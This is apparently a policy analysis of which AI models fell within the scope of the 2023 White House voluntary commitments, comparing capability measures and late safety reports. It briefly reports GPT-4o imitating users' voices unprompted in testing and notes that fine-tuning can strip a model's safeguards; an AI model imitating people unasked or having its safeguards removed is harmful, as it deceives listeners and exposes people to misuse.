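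Apple's baseline is the least certain. The White House announced on 26 July 2024 that Apple had signed "the voluntary commitments", which it described as those it had received from 15 companies the previous year, without distinguishing the July and September texts. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, did not specify a version either when he called the signature "a natural outgrowth" of the AI products that Apple had presented in June (Tech Brew, *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI*, 2024).

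Apple probably signed the September text, though nobody seems to have published the document with Apple's name on it. The September text was the most recent version when Apple signed, so it would have been the natural one to offer, and the July list of models was a year old by then. *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety* (Crouse, 2024) dates the White House's first announcement of the commitments to September 2023. The first announcement was in July, so Crouse may have been working from the September text or may simply have made a mistake.

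Which version applies matters a good deal for Apple. The September text compares each new Apple model only with Apple's own previous best, so ordinary progress would bring its models into scope. Under the July text, the limited commitments would apply only to Apple models more powerful than the best in the world. The fixed reading would then leave unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023, when the drafters wrote the clause, or to July 2024, when Apple accepted it, a question that does not arise for the other companies.

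## How to tell whether one model is overall more powerful than another

Neither version of the commitments specifies how to measure power, who should compare the models, or when. In practice the company decides, and outsiders can check its decision only afterwards.

There is also no standard measure of a model's overall power. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, it noted that long-term improvement has "no single, objective measure". Four kinds of evidence could be used instead: a composite of benchmarks, people's blind preferences between two models' answers, training compute, and the developer's own description. These sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

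### A composite of benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark can show which model is more powerful overall, because each covers a narrow range of skills. Epoch AI also finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score too close to full marks to be told apart. A test that was hard for GPT-4 in 2023 is therefore of little use for ranking the models of 2026, and a test built for 2026 would be too hard to rank most models of 2023, because they would score near zero.

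*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to get around this problem by linking many benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them. Epoch AI used this method to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. According to Epoch's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its staff helped write it, but the index belongs to Epoch alone. The connection is relevant because Google signed the commitments and the index ranks its models, though anyone can inspect the code.

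The mathematics comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best fit a large table of actual results, so nobody sets the difficulties by hand. If models that do well elsewhere fail a benchmark, the calculation gives it a high difficulty, and a good result on it then raises a model's ECI more.

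For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts a score of 50% for a model with an ECI of 130, 52.5% for a model at 131, 73% at 140 and 88% at 150. A lead of one point is therefore hard to see on any single test.

Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, as measured by the research organisation METR. By that rule of thumb, a model with a one-point lead would have a time horizon about 15% longer.

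Of the four measures, the ECI best matches the word "overall" because it combines many kinds of test. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 264 scored models and 59 benchmarks, including tests of competition mathematics, programming, chess puzzles and short factual questions. Some results come from developers, who may publish the most favourable ones. To offset this, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects independent leaderboards. It also acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

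A forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes two more basic objections. The first is that the size of a step on the index depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, so ten points at the bottom may not equal ten points at the top. This matters little here, because the scope clause depends only on which of two models is more powerful. The second, more serious objection is that the index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which may give a distorted picture of general capability. If so, the index could also rank the models in the wrong order.

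### GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus

In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a comparison of how long each record-setting model had held the top score. GPT-4 scored 125.8 and led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus set the next record, 126.9, on 29 February 2024, about seven months after the first companies signed the commitments. If each new model is compared with the best one available on its release day (the moving reading), Claude 3 Opus would be the first language model in scope.

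The scores of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus differ by about one point, which is well within the error. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a range of 121.4 to 133.4 and Claude 3 Opus 124.5 to 131.9. Each model's score lies inside the other's range, so the data are compatible with GPT-4 being the stronger model. The first model whose whole range is above GPT-4's is OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024.

The July text lists only "GPT-4", so the comparison also depends on which version the drafters meant. OpenAI released an updated version in June 2023, a month before the signing, and Epoch AI scores it at only 121.7. That is four points below the March version, about four times the gap between the March version and Claude 3 Opus. Amazon's Nova Pro, from December 2024, scored 123.7. On the fixed reading, which keeps the baseline at July 2023, Nova Pro is above the June GPT-4 and below the March one. The March version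 is the better baseline if it was still available at the signing, because the clause covers "any currently released models", but a difference of two points is too small to support a firm conclusion.

### The record-setters since GPT-4

The table below uses scores that Epoch AI published in July 2026, which run to June. Each row is a day on which a new model beat every earlier one. When several such models came out on one day, the best comes first and the last column lists the others.

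| Release | Best new model | Company | ECI | Range | Others above the old record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 125.8 | 121.4–133.4 | |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.9 | 124.5–131.9 | |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 124.9–131.5 | |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 125.9–132.7 | |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | 127.3–137.5 | |
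| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 133.7–141.2 | o1-preview |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 140.1–147.9 | |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.9 | 142.0–151.6 | |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 144.4–153.0 | o4-mini |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 148.0 | 145.4–155.2 | |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 | |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 | 147.4–157.3 | |
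| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.4 | 150.9–160.4 | |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 | 152.2–161.4 | GPT-5.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 153.8–164.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 | 155.4–165.5 | GPT-5.4 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 | GPT-5.5 |

After GPT-4, new records were set on 16 days, 12 by OpenAI and two each by Anthropic and Google. Counting every model that beat the old record gives 22 models, 17 from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after GPT-4, but the published scores give 17 only if GPT-4 is included. The same three companies appear either way.

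By this measure, if the frontier moves as more powerful models are released, no model by Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or Inflection was ever in scope. On this evidence, the four companies would not have had to red-team or publicly report on any language model in the three years after signing.

The result depends on counting any lead, however small, as "more powerful". Epoch AI does this in its own comparison and acknowledges that some leads ended on differences within the margin of error. If a new model's whole error range had to be above the previous leader's, the table would have no records, because every range overlaps with the one before it. The commitments would then never have applied to any language model. Statisticians would normally use a less strict test, and jumps of about six points, such as those of o1-mini and o1, are probably real. But GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only half a point.

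### Gaps and revisions in the index

Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, so its table lacks scores for some models. Of the four language models that the July text names, the table has scores for GPT-4 and Claude 2 but not for Google's PaLM 2 or Amazon's Titan. It also has no score for Inflection-1, the only Inflection model it lists. The finding that Inflection never set a record is therefore due to missing data, while the same finding for Meta is based on many scores, all too low to set a record.

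A more important gap is the missing score for the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. The April 2024 version scored higher than Claude 3 Opus. If the November version would have too, the first model in scope on the moving reading came from OpenAI, less than four months after the signing. The February 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also has no score.

Old scores can also change slightly without new tests of the model, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the record with 161 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 160. In the July table GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 has 161.0. On the moving reading, Anthropic's model was therefore in scope according to the June figures and out of scope according to the July ones,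 although neither model had changed. The commitments set no date of measurement, so they leave open which edition should count.

Meta came closest to the record in July 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.0 and the record was 130.0. Another recalculation could conceivably reverse that order too. But Llama 3.1-405B is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it, and Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of such models train for benchmarks more aggressively than others. Its score may therefore be too high.

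Other composites can rank the same models differently. Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes its own index and keeps some test material private to make it harder for developers to prepare for the questions. In early September 2026, it ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second, both newer than the models in Epoch's table. Meta ranked third among developers, still behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

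### Blind preferences

Another approach is a blind comparison, in which someone types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. With enough votes, a statistician can calculate a rating for each model, often called an Elo rating after the system for ranking chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that people will prefer one model's answer to the other's. The formula has the same shape as the one behind the ECI, with a rival model in place of the benchmark.

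These votes cover questions that no benchmark designer thought of, and they reflect what users find helpful. But they have weaknesses as a measure of power. People may prefer an answer because it is friendly or well laid out, and few voters can check a long proof or a complicated program. Once two models both answer everyday questions well, votes on such questions will barely distinguish them, even if only one could help with a cyberattack.

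The ratings are also purely relative. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a rise in the chance of winning does not translate into an amount of ability. Adding new models can also shift the scale, and Artificial Analysis had to re-anchor the Elo ratings in two of its tests to keep them stable. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style results out of its index because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

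The clause is about which model is more powerful, and people can have good reasons to prefer the weaker of two models. Blind preferences might support a claim about power when other evidence agrees, but a company could hardly rely on them alone to show that a model was out of scope.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. The developer knows this figure as soon as training ends, before anyone has used the model, which is an advantage over every kind of test. This makes compute a good fit for the weight-security commitment, which also covers unreleased models. Several later laws use compute thresholds.

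Compute, however, has become an unreliable measure of power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or around a sixth as many, to train GPT-5, released that August. Yet GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), against 137.6 for GPT-4.5. If power were measured by compute, GPT-5 would have been out of scope under the moving reading on its release day, even though it had the highest ECI of any model at the time.

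The figure for GPT-5 is marked "speculative", but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of almost six to change the order. The data are firmer for gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that illustrates the same point. OpenAI trained it with about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4, and published its weights in August 2025. It scored 140.6 on the ECI, almost 15 points more than GPT-4. On the fixed reading, gpt-oss-120b is out of scope by compute but clearly in scope by the ECI.

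Much of the difference comes from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering. These steps use extra computation every time someone asks a question, and training compute does not include it. More efficient training methods, which get better results from the same number of operations, widen the difference further.

Secrecy also makes it hard to compare models by compute. Of the 22 models that set a new record score after GPT-4, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have a compute estimate in Epoch AI's table, and both estimates are speculative. The largest estimate in the table, also speculative, is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, made by xAI, which did not sign the commitments. The July clause would still count Grok 4, because the baseline is the whole industry and not just the signatories. Outsiders therefore can't tell from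 public figures whether any recent model used more compute than all earlier ones.

### The developer's own description

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, and it often publishes an opinion on how the model compares with others. If a company announces a model as its most capable yet, it has publicly made the comparison that the September text requires. A claim that the model is the best in the world would do the same for the July text. Such announcements are dated and easy to find, and a company would struggle to disown one later.

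A developer's interest in the answer depends on its audience, since it gains customers by describing a model as powerful and avoids obligations by describing the same model as a modest update. A developer's claim that its model is superior is fairly good evidence that the model was in scope, because the claim brings obligations, while a statement that a model is not at the frontier is weaker evidence that it was out of scope, because the statement excuses the company from work. This is why OpenAI's remarks on GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 became part of the disputes of 2025.

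Companies also use grand labels for families of models. Epoch AI's table describes GPT-5 mini as a smaller version of OpenAI's "latest flagship frontier model". GPT-5 mini scored 145.8 on the ECI, below o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The family's label would put GPT-5 mini in scope, but on the moving reading its ECI score puts it out of scope under both texts.

### "Overall" after reasoning models

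In July 2023, a person hardly needed an index to identify the most powerful model overall on the drafters' list. GPT-4's ECI was more than six points above Claude 2's. "Overall" became harder to apply in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, because extra reasoning helps much more with multi-step problems, such as mathematics and programming, than with questions that depend on knowing an obscure fact.

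GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI describes as the largest model in the GPT series, scored 137.6 on the index. OpenAI had released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, a month earlier, and it scored 141.4. By this measure o3-mini is more powerful, but someone who cares mainly about breadth of knowledge could reasonably disagree. The commitments do not explain how to weigh breadth against reasoning.

Besides the index's general score, Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, which can show when a model is stronger in one field than overall. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch keeps the difficulty of each benchmark fixed and recalculates the model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. It gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, so in mathematics it performs like a model with a general score of 160. If the highest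 general score so far were 157, this model would be outside the scope of the commitments, even if no other model were as good at mathematics.

"Overall" could mean at least two things here: better on average, which is how the index works, or better at nearly everything. Under the stricter meaning, many pairs of models would have no winner because each would be ahead in some field, and the commitments would never cover a model that wins no comparison. Better on average is the more natural meaning, since people say that one athlete is better overall without claiming that she wins every event. But an average needs weights, and whoever chooses the benchmarks also chooses the weights, even if a statistical method does the calculation.

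The choice of tests matters most for the dangers that the commitments were meant to address. Cyberattacks are one of the five red-teaming areas, but according to Epoch AI, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI had to add 34 of them to produce a separate cyber score. On the moving reading, a company could therefore release the world's best model for breaking into computers and correctly conclude that the July text did not require it to test the model, because the model's general score was a few points below the record.

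## Which models were left out, company by company

The scope clause exempted every generative model that the seven July signatories offered on the day they signed, as well as many of their later models. Signatories released the twelve prominent models compared below between August 2023 and December 2024. Four of them were probably in scope if the baseline moves with the industry frontier, six if it stays at the July 2023 level, and ten if each company compares a new model with its own previous best.

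### What the companies offered on signing day

| Company | Systems available on 21 July 2023 | Why they were exempt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DALL-E 2 | The clause lists GPT-4 and DALL-E 2, and GPT-3.5 was weaker than GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, ten days old | The clause lists it |
| Google | PaLM 2 and the chatbot Bard | The clause lists PaLM 2, and Bard ran on it |
| Amazon | Titan, in a limited preview | The clause lists it |
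| Microsoft | Bing's chatbot and other products using GPT-4 | The clause lists the model inside them |
| Inflection | The chatbot Pi | Its model was weaker than GPT-4 |
| Meta | Llama 2, three days old | It was weaker than GPT-4 |

Inflection was the least known of the seven, a start-up worth about $4 billion according to EDRM's *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI from OpenAI* (2023). The clause doesn't list Inflection's model or Meta's, but both fall under its general description, "any currently released models".

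Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 on 18 July, three days before the White House event. The July text would have exempted the model even if Meta had announced it a week later, because it was weaker than GPT-4. The timing would have mattered under the September text, which would have covered Llama 2 as an improvement on Meta's first Llama model.

Meta had already done much of what the limited commitments require. Its staff and outside testers red-teamed the model, and Meta disclosed known problems in its research paper. However, the announcement describes red-teaming only for the versions fine-tuned for conversation, meaning trained further on examples of good answers. Meta also published the weights of the model as it was before that extra training.

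Titan is an odd entry in a list of released models because AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, at first offered it only as a limited preview. AWS introduced Titan in a post that AWSInsider (2023) dates to 13 April, when it was previewing the models "with a few customers" and planned to offer them more widely in the coming months. On 28 September, AWS's *Amazon Titan Embeddings is now generally available* (2023) described that model as the first in the Titan family to reach general availability. Titan Text Lite and Titan Text Express, which write text, became generally available on 29 November (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

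So no Titan model was generally available when Amazon signed. The first to become generally available was Titan Embeddings, a non-generative model that converts text into lists of numbers representing its meaning, which a search engine can compare.

The drafters may have accepted Titan's status without checking it, or they may have counted a limited preview as a release. If previews count, and if the July baseline moves as stronger models are released, a private trial of a very strong model would raise the baseline for every other company, even though outsiders couldn't test the model's strength. The company running the trial wouldn't have to red-team the model or report on it.

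The listing of Titan also helped Amazon. The company's first text generator became generally available more than four months after the signing but was still exempt, because the July text covered only models more powerful than those it listed, including Titan. Amazon may have improved Titan during those months, but the text has no rule for a model that changes and keeps its name.

### The main releases to the end of 2024

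The table below uses Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores where they exist and the companies' own comparisons for the other models. The September column compares each model with the best its developer had produced by the day of release. Each company signed only one of the two texts, so the results under the other are hypothetical.

| Release | July text, fixed reading | July text, moving reading | September text | Safety report |
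|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI), November 2023 | Probably in | Probably in | In | Apparently none of its own |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google), February 2024 | Probably in | Unclear | In | Technical report two months before release |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), March 2024 | Narrowly in | Narrowly in | In | Model card at launch |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic), March 2024 | Probably out | Out | Unclear | Same card as Opus |
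| Inflection-2.5 (Inflection), March 2024 | Out | Out | In | Apparently none |
| Command R+ (Cohere), April 2024 | Probably out | Out | In | Model card |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), May 2024 | Probably in | Narrowly in | In | System card 87 days after launch |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia), June 2024 | Probably out | Out | In | Technical report at launch |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI), July 2024 | Unclear | Out | Out | None of its own |
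| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), July 2024 | Probably in | Narrowly out | In | Research paper and model card at launch |
| o1 (OpenAI), December 2024 | In | In | In | System card at launch |
| Nova Pro (Amazon), December 2024 | Unclear | Out | In | Technical report and model card at launch |

Google released Gemini 1.0 in stages. In December 2023 it put the middle-sized version, Gemini 1.0 Pro, into Bard and compared it mainly with GPT-3.5, so Pro was out of scope under the July text. Google claimed that the larger version, Ultra, beat GPT-4 on 30 of 32 benchmarks. That would put Ultra in scope on the fixed reading, but Google's comparison did not include GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had introduced in the meantime.

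Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet together on 4 March 2024. (Epoch AI's table lists Opus under 29 February, the date in the model's version name.) The September text covered Sonnet if Anthropic compared it with Claude 2.1, its previous best model, but not if Anthropic compared it with Opus.

Inflection gave the clearest account of a model that fell short of the frontier. It announced on 7 March 2024 that Inflection-2.5 achieved more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. Twelve days later Mustafa Suleyman, who had represented the company at the White House, left for Microsoft with much of the staff. By then Inflection had been a signatory for eight months and had probably never released a model covered by the five commitments that were limited to models more powerful than the existing frontier.

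Whether a model was in scope is a poor guide to whether its developer published a safety report. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia published reports on models that were out of scope on the moving reading, but OpenAI seems to have published no separate card for GPT-4 Turbo, which was probably in scope on every reading.

GPT-4 Turbo is therefore the best candidate for a breach of the reporting commitment in this period. OpenAI would have had three defences. It first released the model as a preview, which might not count as a significant public release, but this defence ended when the model became generally available in April 2024. OpenAI could also have called the model an update to GPT-4, which already had a system card, rather than a new model. Finally, the model's lead over GPT-4 on the ECI is under two points, well within the margin of error.

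These defences are not obviously wrong, but they are awkward. A company that advertises a model as better than GPT-4 can't easily argue that it was no more powerful, and anyone who wanted to know how GPT-4 Turbo behaved under attack would have had to rely on tests of an older model.

### GPT-4o and its late system card

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first model to process text, images and sound in a single neural network. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024 and published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, almost three months later. The introduction describes the card as "consistent with" the White House commitments.

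According to its system card, GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, and did better in other languages and on images and sound. If "overall more powerful" means better on average, GPT-4o was more powerful than GPT-4 Turbo. But someone who used only English text would have noticed little difference in ability, so GPT-4o is a fairly weak example of a new frontier.

OpenAI didn't use that argument to avoid the commitments. In a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal reprinted in July 2024, three unnamed people said members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush their tests to meet the launch date. The testers fitted the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week. An OpenAI representative acknowledged the timing was "squeezed" but said a week was sufficient. If the results were alarming, the company planned to launch an earlier version that the team had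 already tested.

OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company had run extensive internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments and had held back some features for further safety work. A White House spokeswoman replied that Biden expected companies to meet their commitments on independent testing and transparency. Neither mentioned the scope clause, which suggests that both regarded GPT-4o as covered. This doesn't settle what "current" means, because the model was above the baseline on either reading.

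Some of the testing took place after the launch, according to the dates in the system card. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked in four phases from early March to late June. The first phase involved 10 testers and early versions of the model, and the last involved 65, who used the voice feature in OpenAI's iPhone app. Testing of the version for software developers was still under way when OpenAI published the card.

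OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure under a scheme agreed by the G7 countries, says the company worked with the 100 testers "before launching GPT-4o". That is hard to reconcile with a launch in May. The figure probably refers to the voice feature, which OpenAI held back until late July and which is the main subject of the card. Closer to the May launch, OpenAI gave the number of testers as more than 70.

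The commitments set no minimum length for tests and no deadline for reports, so OpenAI would not have broken them on either count. But people were using a model that OpenAI itself treated as covered, and for 87 days they could not read the report on it. OpenAI also launched a second model from the same family during that time.

### Small, fine-tuned and derived models

Most models that companies release are not attempts to beat the best in the world. In November 2023, Amazon (2023) listed about a dozen new or recent additions to Bedrock, its service for renting AI models from several developers. Four were embeddings models, which don't generate anything. The language models included Llama 2, Titan Text and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, and probably none of them was more powerful than GPT-4. The July commitments therefore probably covered none of the language models in the announcement, even though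 it widened many businesses' access to generative AI.

Under either text, the models most likely to be exempt are those that companies make from, or alongside, a larger model. They include small, distilled and fine-tuned versions, and products that put a new interface or new tools around an old model.

OpenAI's small version of GPT-4o, released on 18 July 2024, is a good example. OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* (2024) called it the company's "most cost-efficient small model" and listed it at 15 cents per million input tokens, the word fragments that models process. That was more than 60% cheaper than GPT-3.5 Turbo and, according to OpenAI, about a tenth of the price of "previous frontier models", which implies that the new model was not a frontier model.

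The evidence on the fixed reading is mixed. OpenAI reported that people preferred GPT-4o mini's answers to GPT-4's in blind comparisons, but also that the model scored 82% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, where GPT-4 had scored about 86%. GPT-4o mini was clearly out of scope on the moving reading and under the September text, because OpenAI already had GPT-4o.

OpenAI nevertheless linked GPT-4o mini to the commitments. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Slimmer, Cheaper GPT-4o Mini* (2024) reported that the small model's safety measures were in line with them, and that outside experts' tests of GPT-4o had helped to improve both models. The best argument for exempting small models is that if a developer has thoroughly tested a large model, testing a small one that can do less may add little.

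But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not have the same safeguards. GPT-4o mini was the first model OpenAI trained with its instruction hierarchy, a method that teaches a model to prioritize a developer's instructions over those of a user who tries to override them. Tests of GPT-4o could not have shown how well that method worked. The public also could not read about those tests when GPT-4o mini was released, because OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card three weeks later. A cheaper model may also reach more people who want to misuse it.

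Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2024. It made Flash by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, in this case Gemini 1.5 Pro. Flash kept much of Pro's ability at a lower cost. On the moving reading, Flash was out of scope under both texts because Google had already produced Pro. Google described both models in the same technical report, so readers lost little here, but the commitments did not require Google to cover Flash.

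Fine-tuning raises a different problem, because it can change how a model behaves without making it much more capable. Amazon's Bedrock service trains a private copy of a model on labelled examples that the customer supplies. AWS wrote in April 2023 that 20 examples could be enough. By November, customers could fine-tune Cohere's Command, Meta's Llama 2 and Amazon's Titan text models.

Under the commitments, no signatory had to test or report on the models that Amazon's customers fine-tuned. The developer had already released the original, Amazon was not releasing the copy to the public, and the customer had usually not signed the commitments. This is reasonable when a shop trains a model to write about its products in its own style, but less reassuring when someone removes a model's safeguards. Fist explained in the CNAS commentary that someone with access to a model's weights can use fine-tuning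 to restore dangerous behaviour that the developer had suppressed. Removing a safeguard doesn't raise a model's score on a general benchmark, so a test based on overall power would miss it.

Signatories also publish fine-tuned models. In October 2024 Nvidia released Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's Llama models that Nvidia had trained further on people's preferences. Nvidia reported that the model beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three automated tests of how helpful an answer is. Those tests measure one aspect of performance, so the model probably wasn't above the July baseline on the moving reading. Under the September text, it is unclear whether Nvidia or Meta "produced" the model, and whether a gain in helpfulness makes it more powerful than Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-4 340B.

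Finally, a company can build a new product on an old model. On signing day, examples included Microsoft's GPT-4 products and Amazon's CodeWhisperer, a code-suggestion tool that had been generally available since April. Amazon's agents are a more telling example because they can do more than the model alone. A customer chooses a model, writes instructions in ordinary English and connects the agent to company systems. The agent then plans the steps of a task, identifies missing information and sends requests to those systems, for example to book a trip or process an insurance claim.

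The companies promised to consider five areas in red-teaming, including the effects of connecting a model to tools. But that promise covers only "new models within scope", and Amazon's agents ran on models that customers already had. Amazon could therefore let those models act on other systems without triggering the commitment to test for that risk. It may well have tested the agents anyway, and the same announcement included a preview of filters for harmful requests.

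### Images, audio and video

DALL-E 2, the clause's baseline for image generators, came out in 2022 and was probably no longer the best by July 2023. Midjourney, which never signed, had released version 5 of its image generator in March, and many users thought its pictures more realistic. Stability AI, which signed in September, developed Stable Diffusion. AWS had described it in April as the most popular image model of its kind.

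If a July signatory had launched an image generator better than DALL-E 2 but worse than Midjourney's, the model would seem to be in scope based on the named example but not based on the general description, "any currently released models". The general description is the better guide because the drafters offered DALL-E 2 as one of the models it includes. Still, a company reading the sentence quickly might think it only had to compare its model with DALL-E 2. Image quality is also partly a matter of taste, and the ECI does not rank image generators.

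In the labelling commitment, companies promised to develop watermarks or provenance data for images and sound only from in-scope systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed". The commitment sets no deadline, so each company decides when that is. Systems released earlier are exempt, and nothing in the text brings them into scope later. A company that works slowly therefore gets a longer exemption, though one that never developed a watermark would break its promise.

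OpenAI opened DALL-E 3 to paying ChatGPT users in October 2023 and published a system card that month. The model was clearly better than DALL-E 2, so it was in scope for testing and reporting if DALL-E 2 is the baseline, and perhaps also if Midjourney's model is. OpenAI did not begin attaching data to the images using C2PA, an industry standard for recording in a file which tool made it, until February 2024. By then DALL-E 3 had been available for about four months, so the labelling commitment did not cover it, though OpenAI labelled the images anyway once it had the means.

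Amazon previewed Titan Image Generator in November 2023 with an invisible watermark on every image, which it described as building on its White House commitments. It did not claim that the model was better than DALL-E 3, which had come out the previous month. If the frontier moves as new models come out, Titan was probably exempt, so Amazon seems to have gone beyond the wording of the commitments too.

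These labels have limits even when companies apply them to everything. Caleb Withers, another of the CNAS analysts, warned that people can generally defeat a watermark by editing the content. Amazon said it had designed its watermark to resist alteration, but it made that claim in a product announcement. Withers also called the omission of text a missed opportunity, because the most powerful systems of the day mainly produced text. The scope clause made this worse by limiting the commitment to those same systems.

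The clause gives no audio or video example, although both kinds of generator existed. Meta had published MusicGen, which composes short pieces of music from a written description, a month before it signed. Under a literal reading, an audio generator would be in scope only if it were more powerful overall than GPT-4, which a model that only makes music could never be. Comparing audio generators with each other would be more sensible, and "e.g." leaves room for that, but the drafters provided for separate treatment only "in the case of image generation".

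GPT-4o's voice feature avoids this difficulty because the model's general abilities put it in scope, but the feature may fall under another exception. The labelling commitment excludes content designed to be easily recognisable as coming from a company's AI system, "such as the default voices of AI assistants". OpenAI allowed GPT-4o to speak only in preset voices that it had created with actors. On a generous reading, these are default voices, so the audio needed no watermark.

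It is less certain that listeners would recognise the voices as AI. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could answer in about a third of a second, roughly as fast as a person in conversation. Someone who had never used ChatGPT might well mistake a recording of it for a human. But the exception depends on how the company designed the voice, not on whether listeners recognise it.

During testing, GPT-4o also occasionally imitated the voice of the person speaking to it without being asked. An imitation of a real person is not a default voice, so the exception would not cover it. OpenAI added a second program that compares the output with the approved voice and ends the conversation if they differ. In OpenAI's internal tests, it caught every meaningful deviation but also ended some conversations unnecessarily, more often in languages other than English. The safeguards OpenAI listed against unauthorised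 voices, which were training on the approved voices and this check, would not help anyone identify a recording already in circulation.

The commitments give the least guidance on video, for which they name no baseline model. OpenAI released Sora, its video generator, to paying users in December 2024, with a system card, C2PA data and visible watermarks by default. OpenAI had its provenance system by then, so Sora met the condition about timing, but it was unclear which models Sora had to surpass to be covered. If it had to be more powerful overall than GPT-4, it was exempt, since it could not answer questions or write programs. If it only had to be more powerful than other video generators, someone would have had to rank them, and several companies outside the commitments already had strong ones on the market.

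## Releases disputed in 2025: GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the spring of 2025, journalists, researchers and policy groups criticised OpenAI and Google for releasing powerful models without the safety reports they had promised, or long before publishing them. OpenAI has a reasonable defence under the scope clause if the baseline moves with the industry frontier. Google has no defence under the clause on any reading, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably the most powerful model on the market when it was released. Google could still argue that an experimental version is not a public release, or that a late report keeps the promise.

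The table below covers the three disputed models and Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. The September column is hypothetical because OpenAI and Google both signed the July text.

| Release | July text, fixed reading | July text, moving reading | September text | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI), early 2025 | Probably in | Probably in | Probably in | System card weeks after launch |
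| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI), 27 February 2025 | In | Probably out | Probably out | System card at launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), 25 March 2025 | In | In | In | Six-page card after 22 days, longer report in late June |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI), 14 April 2025 | In | Probably out | Probably out | None of its own |

### GPT-4.5

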